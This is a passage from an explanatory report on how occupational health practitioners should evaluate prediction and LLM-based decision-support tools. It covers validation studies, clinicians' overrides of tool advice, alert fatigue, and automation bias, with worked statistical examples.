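| 332 litigated cases | 648 | 120 | 97 | 225 | 213 |

All the estimates were far too low, and SWIM's were lower than those of the two more experienced managers. In non-litigated cases, SWIM's estimates were similar to Manager A's, as Yeung and colleagues emphasise, but both were about 160 days short of the actual average.

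Yeung and colleagues' statistical argument is also weak. They treat the lack of a significant difference between two sets of estimates as evidence that the sets are similar, when it may only mean that the test failed to detect a difference. The test also compared the sets as a whole, so shuffling SWIM's 110 predictions at random among the workers would not have changed the result. They also calculated a case-by-case measure of agreement, on which anything below 0.5 counts as poor. SWIM scored 0.18 against actual sick leave in non-litigated cases, and the managers scored between 0.16 and 0.32.

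The study probably understates how well case managers can estimate sick leave. They knew the worker's age, occupation, injury and a few other facts about the job and the accident, but not how the worker felt about returning or whether a lawyer was involved, which they could normally find out by telephone. They were also asked to estimate the "initial" sick leave, which a manager might have taken to mean something shorter than the whole absence. Only three managers took part, all volunteers, and two worked for the same company, where they may have followed the same guidelines for estimating costs. The apparent advantage of experience could just as easily come from that company's guidelines.

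The developers' test and the later one also involved different kinds of cases. In the developers' ordinary cases, the managers' estimates were wrong by only 16 days on average, so most of those absences must have been fairly short. About a third of the insurer's cases were fractures. SWIM may be useful for injuries that cause short absences and still be badly wrong about a scaffolder with a complicated fracture.

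### Perfect agreement in Italy

Vella, Senia and colleagues (2026), in *Application of large language models as decision support tools in occupational health*, tested how well Perplexity Pro, a commercial LLM-based system, judged fitness for work. They gave it the anonymised health records and risk documents of 134 men at a company that builds and maintains electrical networks. An experienced occupational physician judged the same men, and the system and the physician agreed on every one. Both found 96 fit, 27 fit with limitations such as no heavy lifting or no work at heights, and 11 fit with prescriptions, which here meant more frequent check-ups.

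Vella and colleagues report this as a Cohen's kappa of 1.00. Kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It is a sensible measure here because most of the men were fit. Someone who declared all 134 fit would have agreed with the physician on 72% of them but had a kappa of 0.

Perfect agreement is surprising for a judgement that involves so much discretion, but the system may have been repeating the physician's earlier decisions. All the men had worked for the company for at least three years, and the physician had been in charge of its health surveillance for more than three, so the files could easily have contained restrictions the physician had already set. Vella and colleagues do not mention removing them.

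The system did less well at planning health surveillance. It left out the physician's alcohol tests for electricians and construction workers, who work more than two metres above the ground, and drug tests for heavy-vehicle drivers and warehouse workers. It also left out the tetanus immunity checks that the physician wanted for five of the eight job groups. For six job groups, which contained 129 of the 134 men, the system's plan lacked at least one of the physician's tests.

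Vella and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the interpretation of regulations and knowledge of the site, and do not consider them clinically relevant omissions. That seems generous, because a drug problem in a lorry driver could kill someone. The perfect kappa is also less impressive because the system based its fitness judgements on records from surveillance that the physician had designed. If the company had followed the system's own plan, the drivers' files would have contained no drug test results.

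Even without these problems, agreement with one physician would not prove that the system was accurate. As with the recorded hospital diagnoses, a mistake shared by the system and the physician counts as a success. If 10 of the 27 men with limitations could safely have done their normal work, the system would still have received a perfect score. A second physician might have disagreed with the first about some of the men. Two colleagues discussed the evaluation with the physician, but the study did not measure how often physicians working independently would agree.

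Neither the physician nor the system declared anyone unfit, so the study cannot show whether the system would recognise an unfit worker. Failing to do so is the mistake that employers and workers would worry about most. The study also included no women.

### Triage in a British service

A British provider, Heales Medical, has tested an LLM-based system on the narrower task of deciding whether a worker referred by an employer should be seen face-to-face or by video, and by a nurse or a doctor. In *OccuTriage*, Sahu, Sun and colleagues (2025) divided this work among eight LLM agents, each of which checks for one thing, such as communication difficulties, substance abuse or a safety problem in the job. The agents assess each case up to five times, and the system uses the majority answer. If any agent on the relevant team classifies the worker as needing a doctor, the system books one.

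Sahu and colleagues tested OccuTriage on 2,589 referrals. On average across the two decisions, it was wrong in 20.2% of cases, compared with 25.1% for the human experts and 43% for a single LLM without the extra structure. The clearest gain was that it sent fewer workers to a nurse when they needed a doctor. OccuTriage made this mistake in 3.1% of referrals and the experts in 9.0%, or roughly 80 cases against 233. Both sent workers to a doctor unnecessarily at about the same rate (14.9% for OccuTriage and 15.0% for the experts).

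These figures are promising, but they depend on what counted as the right answer for each referral. Sahu and colleagues do not explain who decided this, or how many experts took part. They designed the agents to follow Heales's triage rules. If the right answers also came from those rules, the system had an advantage over experts who sometimes departed from the rules for good reasons.

Three of the five authors work for Heales. All the referrals came from Heales, so a provider with different rules would need its own test. But a mistake at this stage is easier to correct than a wrong opinion on fitness, because a nurse who sees a complicated case can still pass it to a doctor.

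### Questions to ask about a tool's validation

A supplier that describes its tool as "validated" should be able to say who ran the test, on which workers and in which years. A practitioner can then compare those workers with the ones they see. A tool tested on construction workers with back injuries may be of little use for office staff with depression, even if the sample was large.

Practitioners can also ask which version the supplier tested. WATT stayed the same unless someone revised it, but the model behind an LLM product can change without the practitioner noticing. OccuTriage ran on small models from the Llama 3 family, and newer ones would probably do better. A supplier that changes the model should still repeat the test, because a model that does better on most cases can make new mistakes on others.

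The practitioner should then find out what counted as a correct answer. Days of sick leave and benefit payments are recorded facts, though a worker can stop receiving benefits without being back at work. A physician's opinion is one person's judgement. Sometimes the outcome is hard to measure. Six Dijkstra (2025), in *What Works for Whom in OP*, set out to develop a machine-learning tool to help occupational physiotherapists advise workers on staying healthy and employable in the long run. Part of the project was to find out whether resilience measures could stand in for that outcome. A tool that accurately predicts a substitute is useful only if the substitute predicts what the practitioner cares about.

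An evaluation should also test the tool using only information that was available at the time of the prediction. Including anything that staff recorded after the decision, or the decision itself, can make a weak tool look excellent. If the supplier claims that the tool beat professionals, those professionals should have had their usual information and the chance to speak to the worker.

For a tool that predicts a number, the practitioner should ask for the average prediction and the average result. Comparing them checks calibration, or whether the predictions are about right overall. A tool can rank workers in the correct order and still be months too optimistic about all of them, which would mislead a manager arranging cover. Suppliers can often correct this error with local data, but a tool that cannot tell short absences from long ones needs more than an adjustment.

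If the answers are reasonable, a service can run Grove and Meehl's suggested side-by-side count before it relies on the tool. Staff should record their own forecast before they see the tool's. The count needs many cases. If a tool is right in 70 of 100 cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 61% to 79%, and with 400 cases the range is still about 66% to 74%. A small service may need to pool its cases with others. Services should repeat the check every year or two in case the tool's accuracy has changed.

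## How often do clinicians set a tool's advice aside, and are they right to?

In two experiments, one with Dutch insurance physicians and one in a Swiss rehabilitation clinic, professionals mostly kept to their own view after seeing a tool's output. A service can therefore check a tool's accuracy carefully and still find that it changes few decisions. Neither experiment can show whether the professionals were right, because neither compared their decisions with what later happened to the workers. In hospitals, researchers have tried to judge whether doctors were right to override drug-safety alerts, and found that they often have good reasons but also dismiss some alerts that matter.

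### Dutch insurance physicians

In the Netherlands, an insurance physician who assesses a benefit claimant also has to forecast how the person's ability to work will change and decide when to see them again. Researchers built a regression model to help, using data on 944 claimants. It predicts the change in a claimant's Work Ability Score over one year. Claimants give this score themselves, rating their current ability to work from 0 to 10 against their lifetime best. A change of at least two points counts as an improvement or a deterioration, and anything smaller counts as no change.

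The researchers tested the model in 2020 in a vignette study, in which professionals judge written cases instead of real patients. Twenty-nine physicians each read six cases based on real claimants' files, making 174 judgements in total. For each case they gave a prognosis and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. They then saw the model's prediction and could change their minds.

| Physician's first prognosis | Judgements | Changed after seeing the model | Average confidence before and after |
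|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 82 | 0 | 7.2, then 7.4 |
| Disagreed with the model | 92 | 20 | 7.0, then 6.0 |

The physicians changed their prognosis in about one in five disagreements with the tool. They had usually been more optimistic than it was, and 15 of the 20 changes were towards a worse prognosis. Disagreement was most common for claimants with both mental and physical limitations.

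The researchers thought the physicians should probably have trusted the model more. In the data used to build it, 63% of its positive predictions and 82% of its negative ones were correct, so it was presumably right in some of the cases where physicians overruled it. But nobody had tested the model on new claimants, and the people in the vignettes were fictitious, so there were no real outcomes to show whether the physicians or the model was right.

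A tool is also right less often when a competent physician disagrees with it than it is overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool correctly answers a yes-or-no question for 70 of 100 claimants and a physician does so for 65. Both are right for 50 claimants and both are wrong for 15. They disagree on the other 35, where the tool is right for 20 and the physician for 15. The tool is therefore right in 57% of disagreements, compared with 70% of all cases. Always following it would still be slightly better than never following it, but a physician with a specific reason to disagree could easily do better than either approach.

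Some of the physicians' optimism may have had little to do with accuracy. The researchers suggest that physicians who are unsure give the claimant the benefit of the doubt and plan a reassessment. This is kind to the individual, but the Dutch benefits agency is short of insurance physicians, and reassessing someone whose condition has not changed takes an appointment away from another claimant.

The fall in confidence also matters. A forecaster ought to become less sure of a forecast when a reasonably accurate source contradicts it, even if it is still the best guess. A physician who still expects improvement but now has doubts might see the claimant sooner, or ask the treating doctor for more information. The experiment would have missed any such effect because it recorded only whether the prognosis changed category.

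Only 8 of the 29 physicians (28%) said they would be willing to use the tool in practice. Another 16 were unsure, and 5 said they probably would not. The main barrier was that they wanted to know more about the tool first, which seems reasonable for a model without external validation. All of them had volunteered for the study, so their colleagues may be even less interested.

This reluctance may extend beyond software. Wind and colleagues had earlier given Dutch insurance physicians the results of physical tests of what claimants could do. When the results contradicted their judgement, only about a third of the physicians changed it.

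### A risk score in a Swiss clinic

*Impact of a non-return-to-work prognostic model (WORRK)* (Plomb-Holmes, Hilfiker and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial with 280 patients at a rehabilitation clinic in Sion. Most were manual workers who still had pain and limited function, typically 9 to 12 months after an accident. The Wallis Occupational Rehabilitation Risk (WORRK) model uses 19 facts about a patient, 12 of them psychosocial, to estimate the probability that the patient will not return to work. Nurses calculated this probability for everyone, but the doctors saw it only for the 141 patients in the intervention group.

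The doctors chose between three programmes. The simple and coaching pathways both lasted about five weeks, with 16 to 18 hours of therapy a week, and the coaching pathway added psychological and often social support. The evaluation pathway lasted about three weeks, with 12 to 14 hours a week, and its main purpose was to establish what the patient could still do. According to the guidance that came with the score, the evaluation pathway should be considered for patients with a risk of 50% to 69% and was probably the best choice above 70%.

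Doctors chose the evaluation pathway for 15 of 139 patients (10.8%) without the score and 20 of 141 (14.2%) with it. The researchers had hoped the score would raise the figure to about 25%. The risk ratio was 1.31 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 2.46), so the result is compatible with anything from a 30% fall to more than a doubling. Some patients changed programme during their stay, and by the end 17 in the control group and 27 in the intervention group were on the evaluation pathway. This difference is larger but could still be due to chance.

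The average risk score was about 61%, with a standard deviation of 19 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly 30% of patients scored above 70%, or a little over 40 in the intervention group. Only 20 patients were on the evaluation pathway, so even if all of them had scored above 70%, the doctors sent more than half of the high scorers elsewhere.

Plomb-Holmes and colleagues think the guidance may have been too weak, since it only made suggestions and explicitly left the choice to the doctor. They point to a back pain trial that gave more specific instructions and had a larger effect on referrals. They also found that doctors were reluctant to give a patient fewer hours of therapy. Two of the four clinicians who used the score believed that the evaluation pathway could disadvantage patients. Many of the clinic's patients also had psychological or social problems, which made the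 coaching pathway attractive.

These explanations suggest that the doctors may have believed the score and rejected only the advice attached to it. WORRK predicts whether someone will return to work, not which programme would help them most. A doctor could accept that a roofer has a 75% risk of never going back and conclude that he needs more therapy, even though the guidance recommended less. Plomb-Holmes and colleagues argue that repeated treatment without improvement can reinforce a patient's sense of being disabled. This is plausible, but their trial did not test it, and when they published, they were still collecting data on who had returned to work.

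A practitioner who wants to override a recommendation can therefore ask whether they disagree with the tool's prediction or with its advice. If they doubt the prediction, they need a fact about the worker that the tool has missed. If they doubt the advice, they need evidence about treatments, because a more accurate prediction would not resolve the disagreement.

### Drug-safety alerts

Much more evidence on overrides comes from prescribing, where software warns a doctor that, for example, two drugs may interact or a dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examined 44 studies of interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 articles,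 *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the figure at 90%.

It is harder to establish whether these overrides were right. Researchers usually ask pharmacists or doctors to read the patient's record and judge the override against set criteria. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 such studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. It was at least 63.4% for allergy alerts, but ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts.

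Part of this spread must come from the criteria, because each study developed its own. Two studies looked at interaction alerts for outpatients between 2009 and 2011. Reviewers judged 12% of the overrides appropriate in one and 68% in the other. Reviewers within a study generally agreed well with one another, but this shows only that they applied their study's criteria consistently.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the source of the 68% figure, examined eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. Even these prescribers were right in 338 of 496 cases. The other 158 overrides exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or heart damage. All five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that looked at actual harm found more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides.

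The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts do little to distinguish good overrides from bad ones. The most common include "will monitor" and that the patient has tolerated the drug before. "Will monitor" is a good reason if somebody then monitors the patient, but a busy prescriber can also pick it from a menu just to dismiss the alert.

Previous tolerance seems to influence prescribers strongly. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down common anti-inflammatory painkillers. Prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%), a low rate for drug alerts. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before, and only about 4% of the rest. Rheumatologists overrode 57% and emergency doctors 4%, perhaps because rheumatologists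 see more patients who have used these drugs for years.

### When a high override rate is reasonable

Emergency doctors at a hospital in Seoul dismissed nearly all of the 382 medication alerts that Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, and they were usually right to do so. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse decided whether each alert was relevant to the patient and whether the doctor had responded appropriately.

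| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alert | 340 | 8 | 6 |

The doctors overrode 355 of the 382 alerts (93%), but only 28 alerts were relevant. The reviewers considered 340 of the overrides (about 96%) justified, so a doctor who had followed every alert would have changed hundreds of good prescriptions.

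The same table shows that the doctors wrongly overrode 15 of the 28 alerts that mattered. They were still far better than chance at picking out the relevant alerts, since they heeded nearly half of these and hardly any of the others. The overall rate of appropriate responses was 92%, but that figure mostly reflects how they handled the irrelevant alerts, which were far more numerous. An occupational health service that wants to know whether its staff override too much should look separately at the alerts that turned out to matter.

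Park and colleagues chose alerts that doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts in their sample is probably lower than in the system as a whole. The reviewers agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant, and less about the doctors' responses. They judged only 28 alerts relevant, so a few different judgements would noticeably change the results.

Half of the study's sample, 182 alerts, came from cases that the computer log had classified as accepted because the doctor had withdrawn the prescription. In at least 155 of these, the doctor ordered the same drug for the same patient again within 48 hours. Studies that rely on logs alone may therefore count many overrides as acceptances.

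### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians receive so many alerts, or so many irrelevant ones, that they start to ignore relevant ones too. A hearing-test alert like the one for press operators could cause this in occupational health. Once an operator's hearing is 15 decibels worse than in his first test, the alert will appear every year, even if his hearing has been stable since. After a few years the nurse closes the banner without reading it, and may do the same when his hearing gets worse again. Comparing each new result with his last confirmed one would avoid most of these repeats.

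The nurse's first few overrides were correct, which made overriding a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes the same process in prescribing, where false alarms lead clinicians to override alerts automatically and then overlook the true ones.

A high override rate does not prove alert fatigue, though researchers often treat it as proof. As the Seoul figures show, doctors may override most alerts because they have read them and found them irrelevant. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a measure of alert fatigue, and that measure was simply the number of alerts. Only three reviews reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

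Ray and colleagues propose looking for a lasting fall in the share of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. The measure would at least distinguish a nurse who has stopped reading the hearing alerts from one who reads them all and rightly dismisses most.

Comparing different kinds of alert can also help explain why prescribers override them. In an outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, included in Poly and colleagues' review, prescribers overrode 77% of allergy alerts, and reviewers considered 92% of those overrides appropriate. Prescribers overrode 60% of interaction alerts, but reviewers considered only 12% of those overrides appropriate. Ray and colleagues point out that general fatigue should produce similar override rates for all kinds of alert. A pattern like this suggests instead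 that prescribers underestimated the danger of interactions in particular, or that the alerts explained it badly.

The best remedy depends on why a clinician overrides an alert. Removing irrelevant alerts should help a clinician who is tired of them. If the clinician has misjudged the danger, removing alerts could make matters worse, and explaining more clearly what might happen to the patient would be more useful.

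### Why clinicians give tools too little weight

Fatigue cannot explain the Dutch experiment, in which each physician saw only six predictions. Another possible explanation is algorithm aversion, a term the psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced in 2015. In their experiments, participants chose whether to bet on an algorithm's forecasts or a human's, which were sometimes their own. Those who had first watched the algorithm make forecasts and mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human. People seemed to forgive a human's mistakes more readily than an algorithm's.

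A physician may judge a tool's errors more harshly than her own. Suppose a tool predicts that a driver will be off work for four weeks, and he is off for nine. The physician would have guessed three, but she puts her own error down to bad luck because the driver's manager was on holiday and could not arrange lighter duties. She takes the tool's smaller error as evidence that it does not work. Recording both forecasts in advance makes this double standard harder to maintain.

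Dietvorst's participants were not clinicians making decisions about patients, and the Dutch physicians never saw the model make a mistake, only that it disagreed with them. However, someone who is confident in a prognosis may take disagreement as a sign of error. The Dutch researchers suspected that the low initial agreement had reduced the physicians' trust. Wind and colleagues' result also suggests a simpler explanation, that people give too little weight to any source that contradicts them.

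Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how professional radiologists combined AI predictions with their own reading of an image. On average, seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance, but contextual information, which the AI did not have, did. The radiologists made two mistakes in using the predictions. They gave them too little weight, and they treated them as statistically independent of their own information when the two overlapped.

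An invented example shows what the second mistake does. Suppose 10% of a group of quarry workers have pneumoconiosis, which is odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that is four times as common in workers with the disease as in those without it. The AI also flags the image, and its flags are six times as common in workers with the disease. If these were independent pieces of evidence, the radiologist could multiply them:

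odds = (1/9) × 4 × 6 = 24/9, a probability of 73%

But the AI may have flagged the image because of the same shadow. Suppose that among workers with such a shadow, a flag is only 1.5 times as common in those who have the disease:

odds = (1/9) × 4 × 1.5 = 6/9, a probability of 40%

The radiologist who multiplies by six has counted the shadow twice. Because the radiologist and the AI agree here, giving the AI too little weight would partly cancel that mistake. When they disagree, the two mistakes can reinforce each other. If the AI has already taken account of what the radiologist saw, the radiologist's reading should add little to its prediction. A radiologist who treats that reading as separate evidence and also discounts the AI will stick to their own view far too often.

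Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to the AI alone or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist using AI. They still report both mistakes in an August 2026 revision. As AI systems become more accurate, underweighting their advice will do more harm.

Occupational health practitioners can seldom hand a whole case over to a tool, so the finding about context is more useful to them. In the Dutch vignettes, the physicians had every fact the model used, so a prognosis based mainly on those facts was not an independent second opinion. They also had details of illness and treatment that the model may have lacked, which gave them a better basis for disagreeing. Likewise, a practitioner who has seen only the questionnaire answers the tool uses has less reason to override it than one who has also visited the site.

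### Leaving the tool unopened

Clinicians can also set a tool aside by never looking at it. This differs from an override because they have not seen the advice, but it has much the same effect. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* trial of SHAKED, an LLM-based decision-support system. The trial covered 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units of an emergency department, only one of which had the system.

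Use in that unit fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. It also fell within shifts, as the odds that a doctor would open the system dropped by 28% with each additional hour. At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 21% chance four hours later.

Yesil attributes the decline within shifts to fatigue. This is plausible, but the hour of the shift is only a rough measure of tiredness. Later hours may also be busier, or include more patients whose diagnosis is already clear. The decline over the four weeks may have a different cause, such as the novelty wearing off.

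The doctors were not obviously wrong, either. Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, but appropriate advice is of little use to a doctor who has already thought of it. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. The odds of a doctor opening the system were about three times as high when a radiology consultation was involved, so doctors seem to have reserved it for cases where they expected it to help.

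Selective use is risky because doctors have to guess in advance when they need help. An occupational physician might open a tool for a complicated heart case at nine in the morning and skip it for a routine back-pain review at five, when she is more likely to overlook something. A service that wants the tool to catch oversights would have to make it part of every assessment, or at least the late ones.

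## How often do clinicians follow advice that is wrong?

Clinicians sometimes ignore good advice, but they also sometimes follow bad advice. In a 2026 experiment, pathology experts changed a correct judgement to an incorrect one after wrong AI advice in about 7% of AI-aided assessments. In an earlier experiment, inexperienced radiologists misjudged about 80% of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. The difference between these results is smaller than it looks, because the 7% is a share of all AI-aided assessments, while the 80% is a share of only the cases with wrong advice.

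### Measuring automation bias

In the strictest test, researchers record a clinician's judgement before and after showing the advice. They count a case as automation bias only if the first judgement was correct, the advice was wrong and the clinician then switched to a wrong answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, trace this test to a review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), *Automation bias*. In the studies that Goddard's team reviewed, in several medical fields, the rate of such reversals was between 6% and 11%. Goddard's team also criticised researchers for usually reporting better overall performance and often overlooking the new errors that the tools caused.

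The rate depends heavily on what researchers divide by. Suppose a tool advises a physician on 100 workers and is wrong about 20 of them. On her own, the physician would be right about 15 of those 20 and wrong about 5. After seeing the advice, she switches to the wrong answer for 6 of the 15 and keeps her own wrong answer for all 5.

| What the researchers count | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful switches as a share of all judgements | 6 of 100 (6%) |
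| Harmful switches as a share of wrong recommendations | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Harmful switches as a share of cases she had right before the wrong advice | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Wrong final answers as a share of wrong recommendations | 11 of 20 (55%) |

All four figures describe the same physician. If the tool were wrong about only 5 workers and she behaved the same way, the first figure would fall to 1.5% and the others would not change. A low share of all judgements can therefore mean that the physician is sceptical or that the tool is rarely wrong. A service that wants to know how well its staff catch the tool's mistakes needs the third figure, which researchers rarely report.

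The strict test has its own drawback, because asking clinicians for a first judgement probably makes them harder to mislead. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians deferred more to an AI's answer if they saw it before forming their own view. The Dutch insurance physicians who mostly kept their prognosis had made it before seeing the score. They might have followed the score more often in a clinic where it is already on the screen when the record opens.

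### An experiment with pathologists

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts judged 20 images alone, then the same images two weeks later with an AI's predictions. The AI was a working model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%.

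In 67 of the 560 AI-aided judgements, the expert crossed the threshold to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake, and 38, or 7% of the 560 judgements, replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

Although the harmful changes outnumbered the helpful ones, the AI made the estimates more accurate on average. The average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. Both results can be true because the average measures how far an estimate is from the truth, not whether it falls on the right side of the threshold. If the truth is 40%, an expert who moves from 60% to 45% has improved a lot without crossing the threshold. An expert who moves from 27% to 23% when the truth is 30% has changed the estimate only slightly, but now gives the wrong answer about the DNA test.

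Occupational health has many such thresholds. A tool could make a physician's estimates of how far drivers can see more accurate on average, yet still move the estimates for a few drivers to the wrong side of the legal limit. A supplier's claim of better average accuracy therefore does not show that its tool leads to better decisions about fitness.

The 7% may understate or overstate how often the AI misled experts. It is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right, so the share among cases where the AI could have misled someone must be higher. But experts often give a slightly different estimate when they see the same image again, so some of the 38 changes might have happened without any AI. A comparison group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how many.

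In Rosbach and colleagues' simple model of the experts' second estimates, the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its prediction was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This suggests that the experts could often tell good advice from bad, but part of the difference may be a statistical effect, because someone whose first estimate was far off would probably come closer to the truth, and so to a good prediction, on a second look even without the AI. Even if the difference is entirely real, the experts moved almost a third of the way towards advice that was worse than their own first estimate.

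### Comparing right advice with wrong advice

Many experiments show clinicians advice that is sometimes wrong, without first recording their own judgement, and compare their accuracy when the advice is right and when it is wrong. The best-known example is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, each time with a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

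The 60-point gap may overstate the harm done by wrong advice, because it also includes any improvement that correct suggestions made over what the radiologists could manage alone.

An experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, also from 2023, separated the two effects by including cases without any advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes how clinicians in 13 US states judged why hospital patients were struggling to breathe. Unaided, they were right 73% of the time. With predictions from a standard AI model this rose to 75.9%, and with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased it fell to 61.7%. The gap between right and wrong advice was therefore 14.2 points, of which the harm from wrong advice made up 11.3. (AuntMinnieEurope counts 572 participants, while The Hospitalist counts 457 in the randomised groups.)

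In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training in AI protects physicians from following wrong advice. They ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group received the recommendations unchanged, and the researchers inserted errors into the other group's recommendations for three of the six cases.

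Assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, and the difference after statistical adjustment was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given error-free advice named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice. These averages include three cases in which both groups saw the same good advice. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, the adjusted difference on those cases was about 28 points.

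The trial cannot show how the physicians would have done alone. Its registration, *Trust or Verify?*, confirms that both groups received LLM advice. If harm and benefit were in the same proportion as in Jabbour's experiment, harm from the wrong advice would account for most of the 14 points. But a good LLM answer can give a physician most of the reasoning as well as the diagnosis, so the error-free advice may have helped much more than Jabbour's AI did. The trial also cannot show whether the training worked, because everyone had it. It shows only that wrong advice could still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training.

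ChatGPT-4o is an old model, but this matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. Physicians would meet such errors less often today, however. The advice was wrong in half of the flawed group's cases and in 30% of the last 40 mammograms, and clinicians would soon stop using a product that bad. A newer model that is wrong once in 50 cases would cause fewer mistakes overall, but each mistake might be harder to catch after 49 correct answers. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) makes the same point about imperfect tools in general, that people miss most errors when a system has been reliable.

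Some evidence comes from ordinary practice, where heart-tracing machines have long printed an automatic interpretation. *Black Box Warning*, an article about LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of printouts that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. An occupational physician who accepted such a reading could take a healthy lorry driver off the road.

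Explaining the AI's reasoning is one possible remedy, but it barely helped in Jabbour's experiment, and Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in a study of 257 medical students that explanations made wrong advice more harmful. In 2026 Qazi's group followed its first trial with *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of behavioural nudges.

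### Missing what the tool has missed

In an omission error, the tool raises no alarm and the clinician stops looking. The pathology experiment didn't test this, because its AI always gave the expert a number to question. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity dropped from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to point out a cancer.

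Eye tracking in the same study showed that when the AI had missed the cancer, radiologists were less likely to look directly at it and looked for a shorter time. Many of them probably missed it because they had searched less and so had less evidence to weigh, rather than because they weighed the evidence and sided with the AI. Telling clinicians to trust their own judgement would not help much here, since they never formed a judgement about the part of the image that showed the cancer.

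*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. This is worrying for health surveillance, where most results are normal. A nurse who has learned that unflagged workers are nearly always well may ask them fewer questions and miss the few who are ill. The strict test would not detect this if the nurse had to take a full history before seeing the result.

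### Would a colleague's mistake mislead them just as much?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads clinicians whatever its source. A physician may well also copy a mistake from a cardiologist's confidently worded letter. If so, an experiment that compares correct with incorrect AI advice measures the effect of wrong information, and researchers should not call that effect automation bias unless they show that the automation contributed to it.

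To isolate automation bias, a study needs a control group that sees the same wrong advice but believes it comes from a human colleague. Any extra mistakes in the AI group would then be automation bias in the strict sense. A third group, given no advice, would show how many mistakes clinicians make anyway. Qazi's trial and Dratsch's experiment had neither of these groups. Jabbour's study included cases without advice, but no group that believed the advice came from a colleague.

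Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, came closest. They gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice written by human experts. About half of the physicians believed the advice came from an AI, and the rest believed it came from an experienced radiologist. The advice was wrong in two of the eight cases. Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and other hospital physicians about 38% better, but the supposed source made no significant difference to either group's accuracy. This supports the objection but doesn't prove that the source is irrelevant, because a modest difference could have gone undetected and there was no group without advice.

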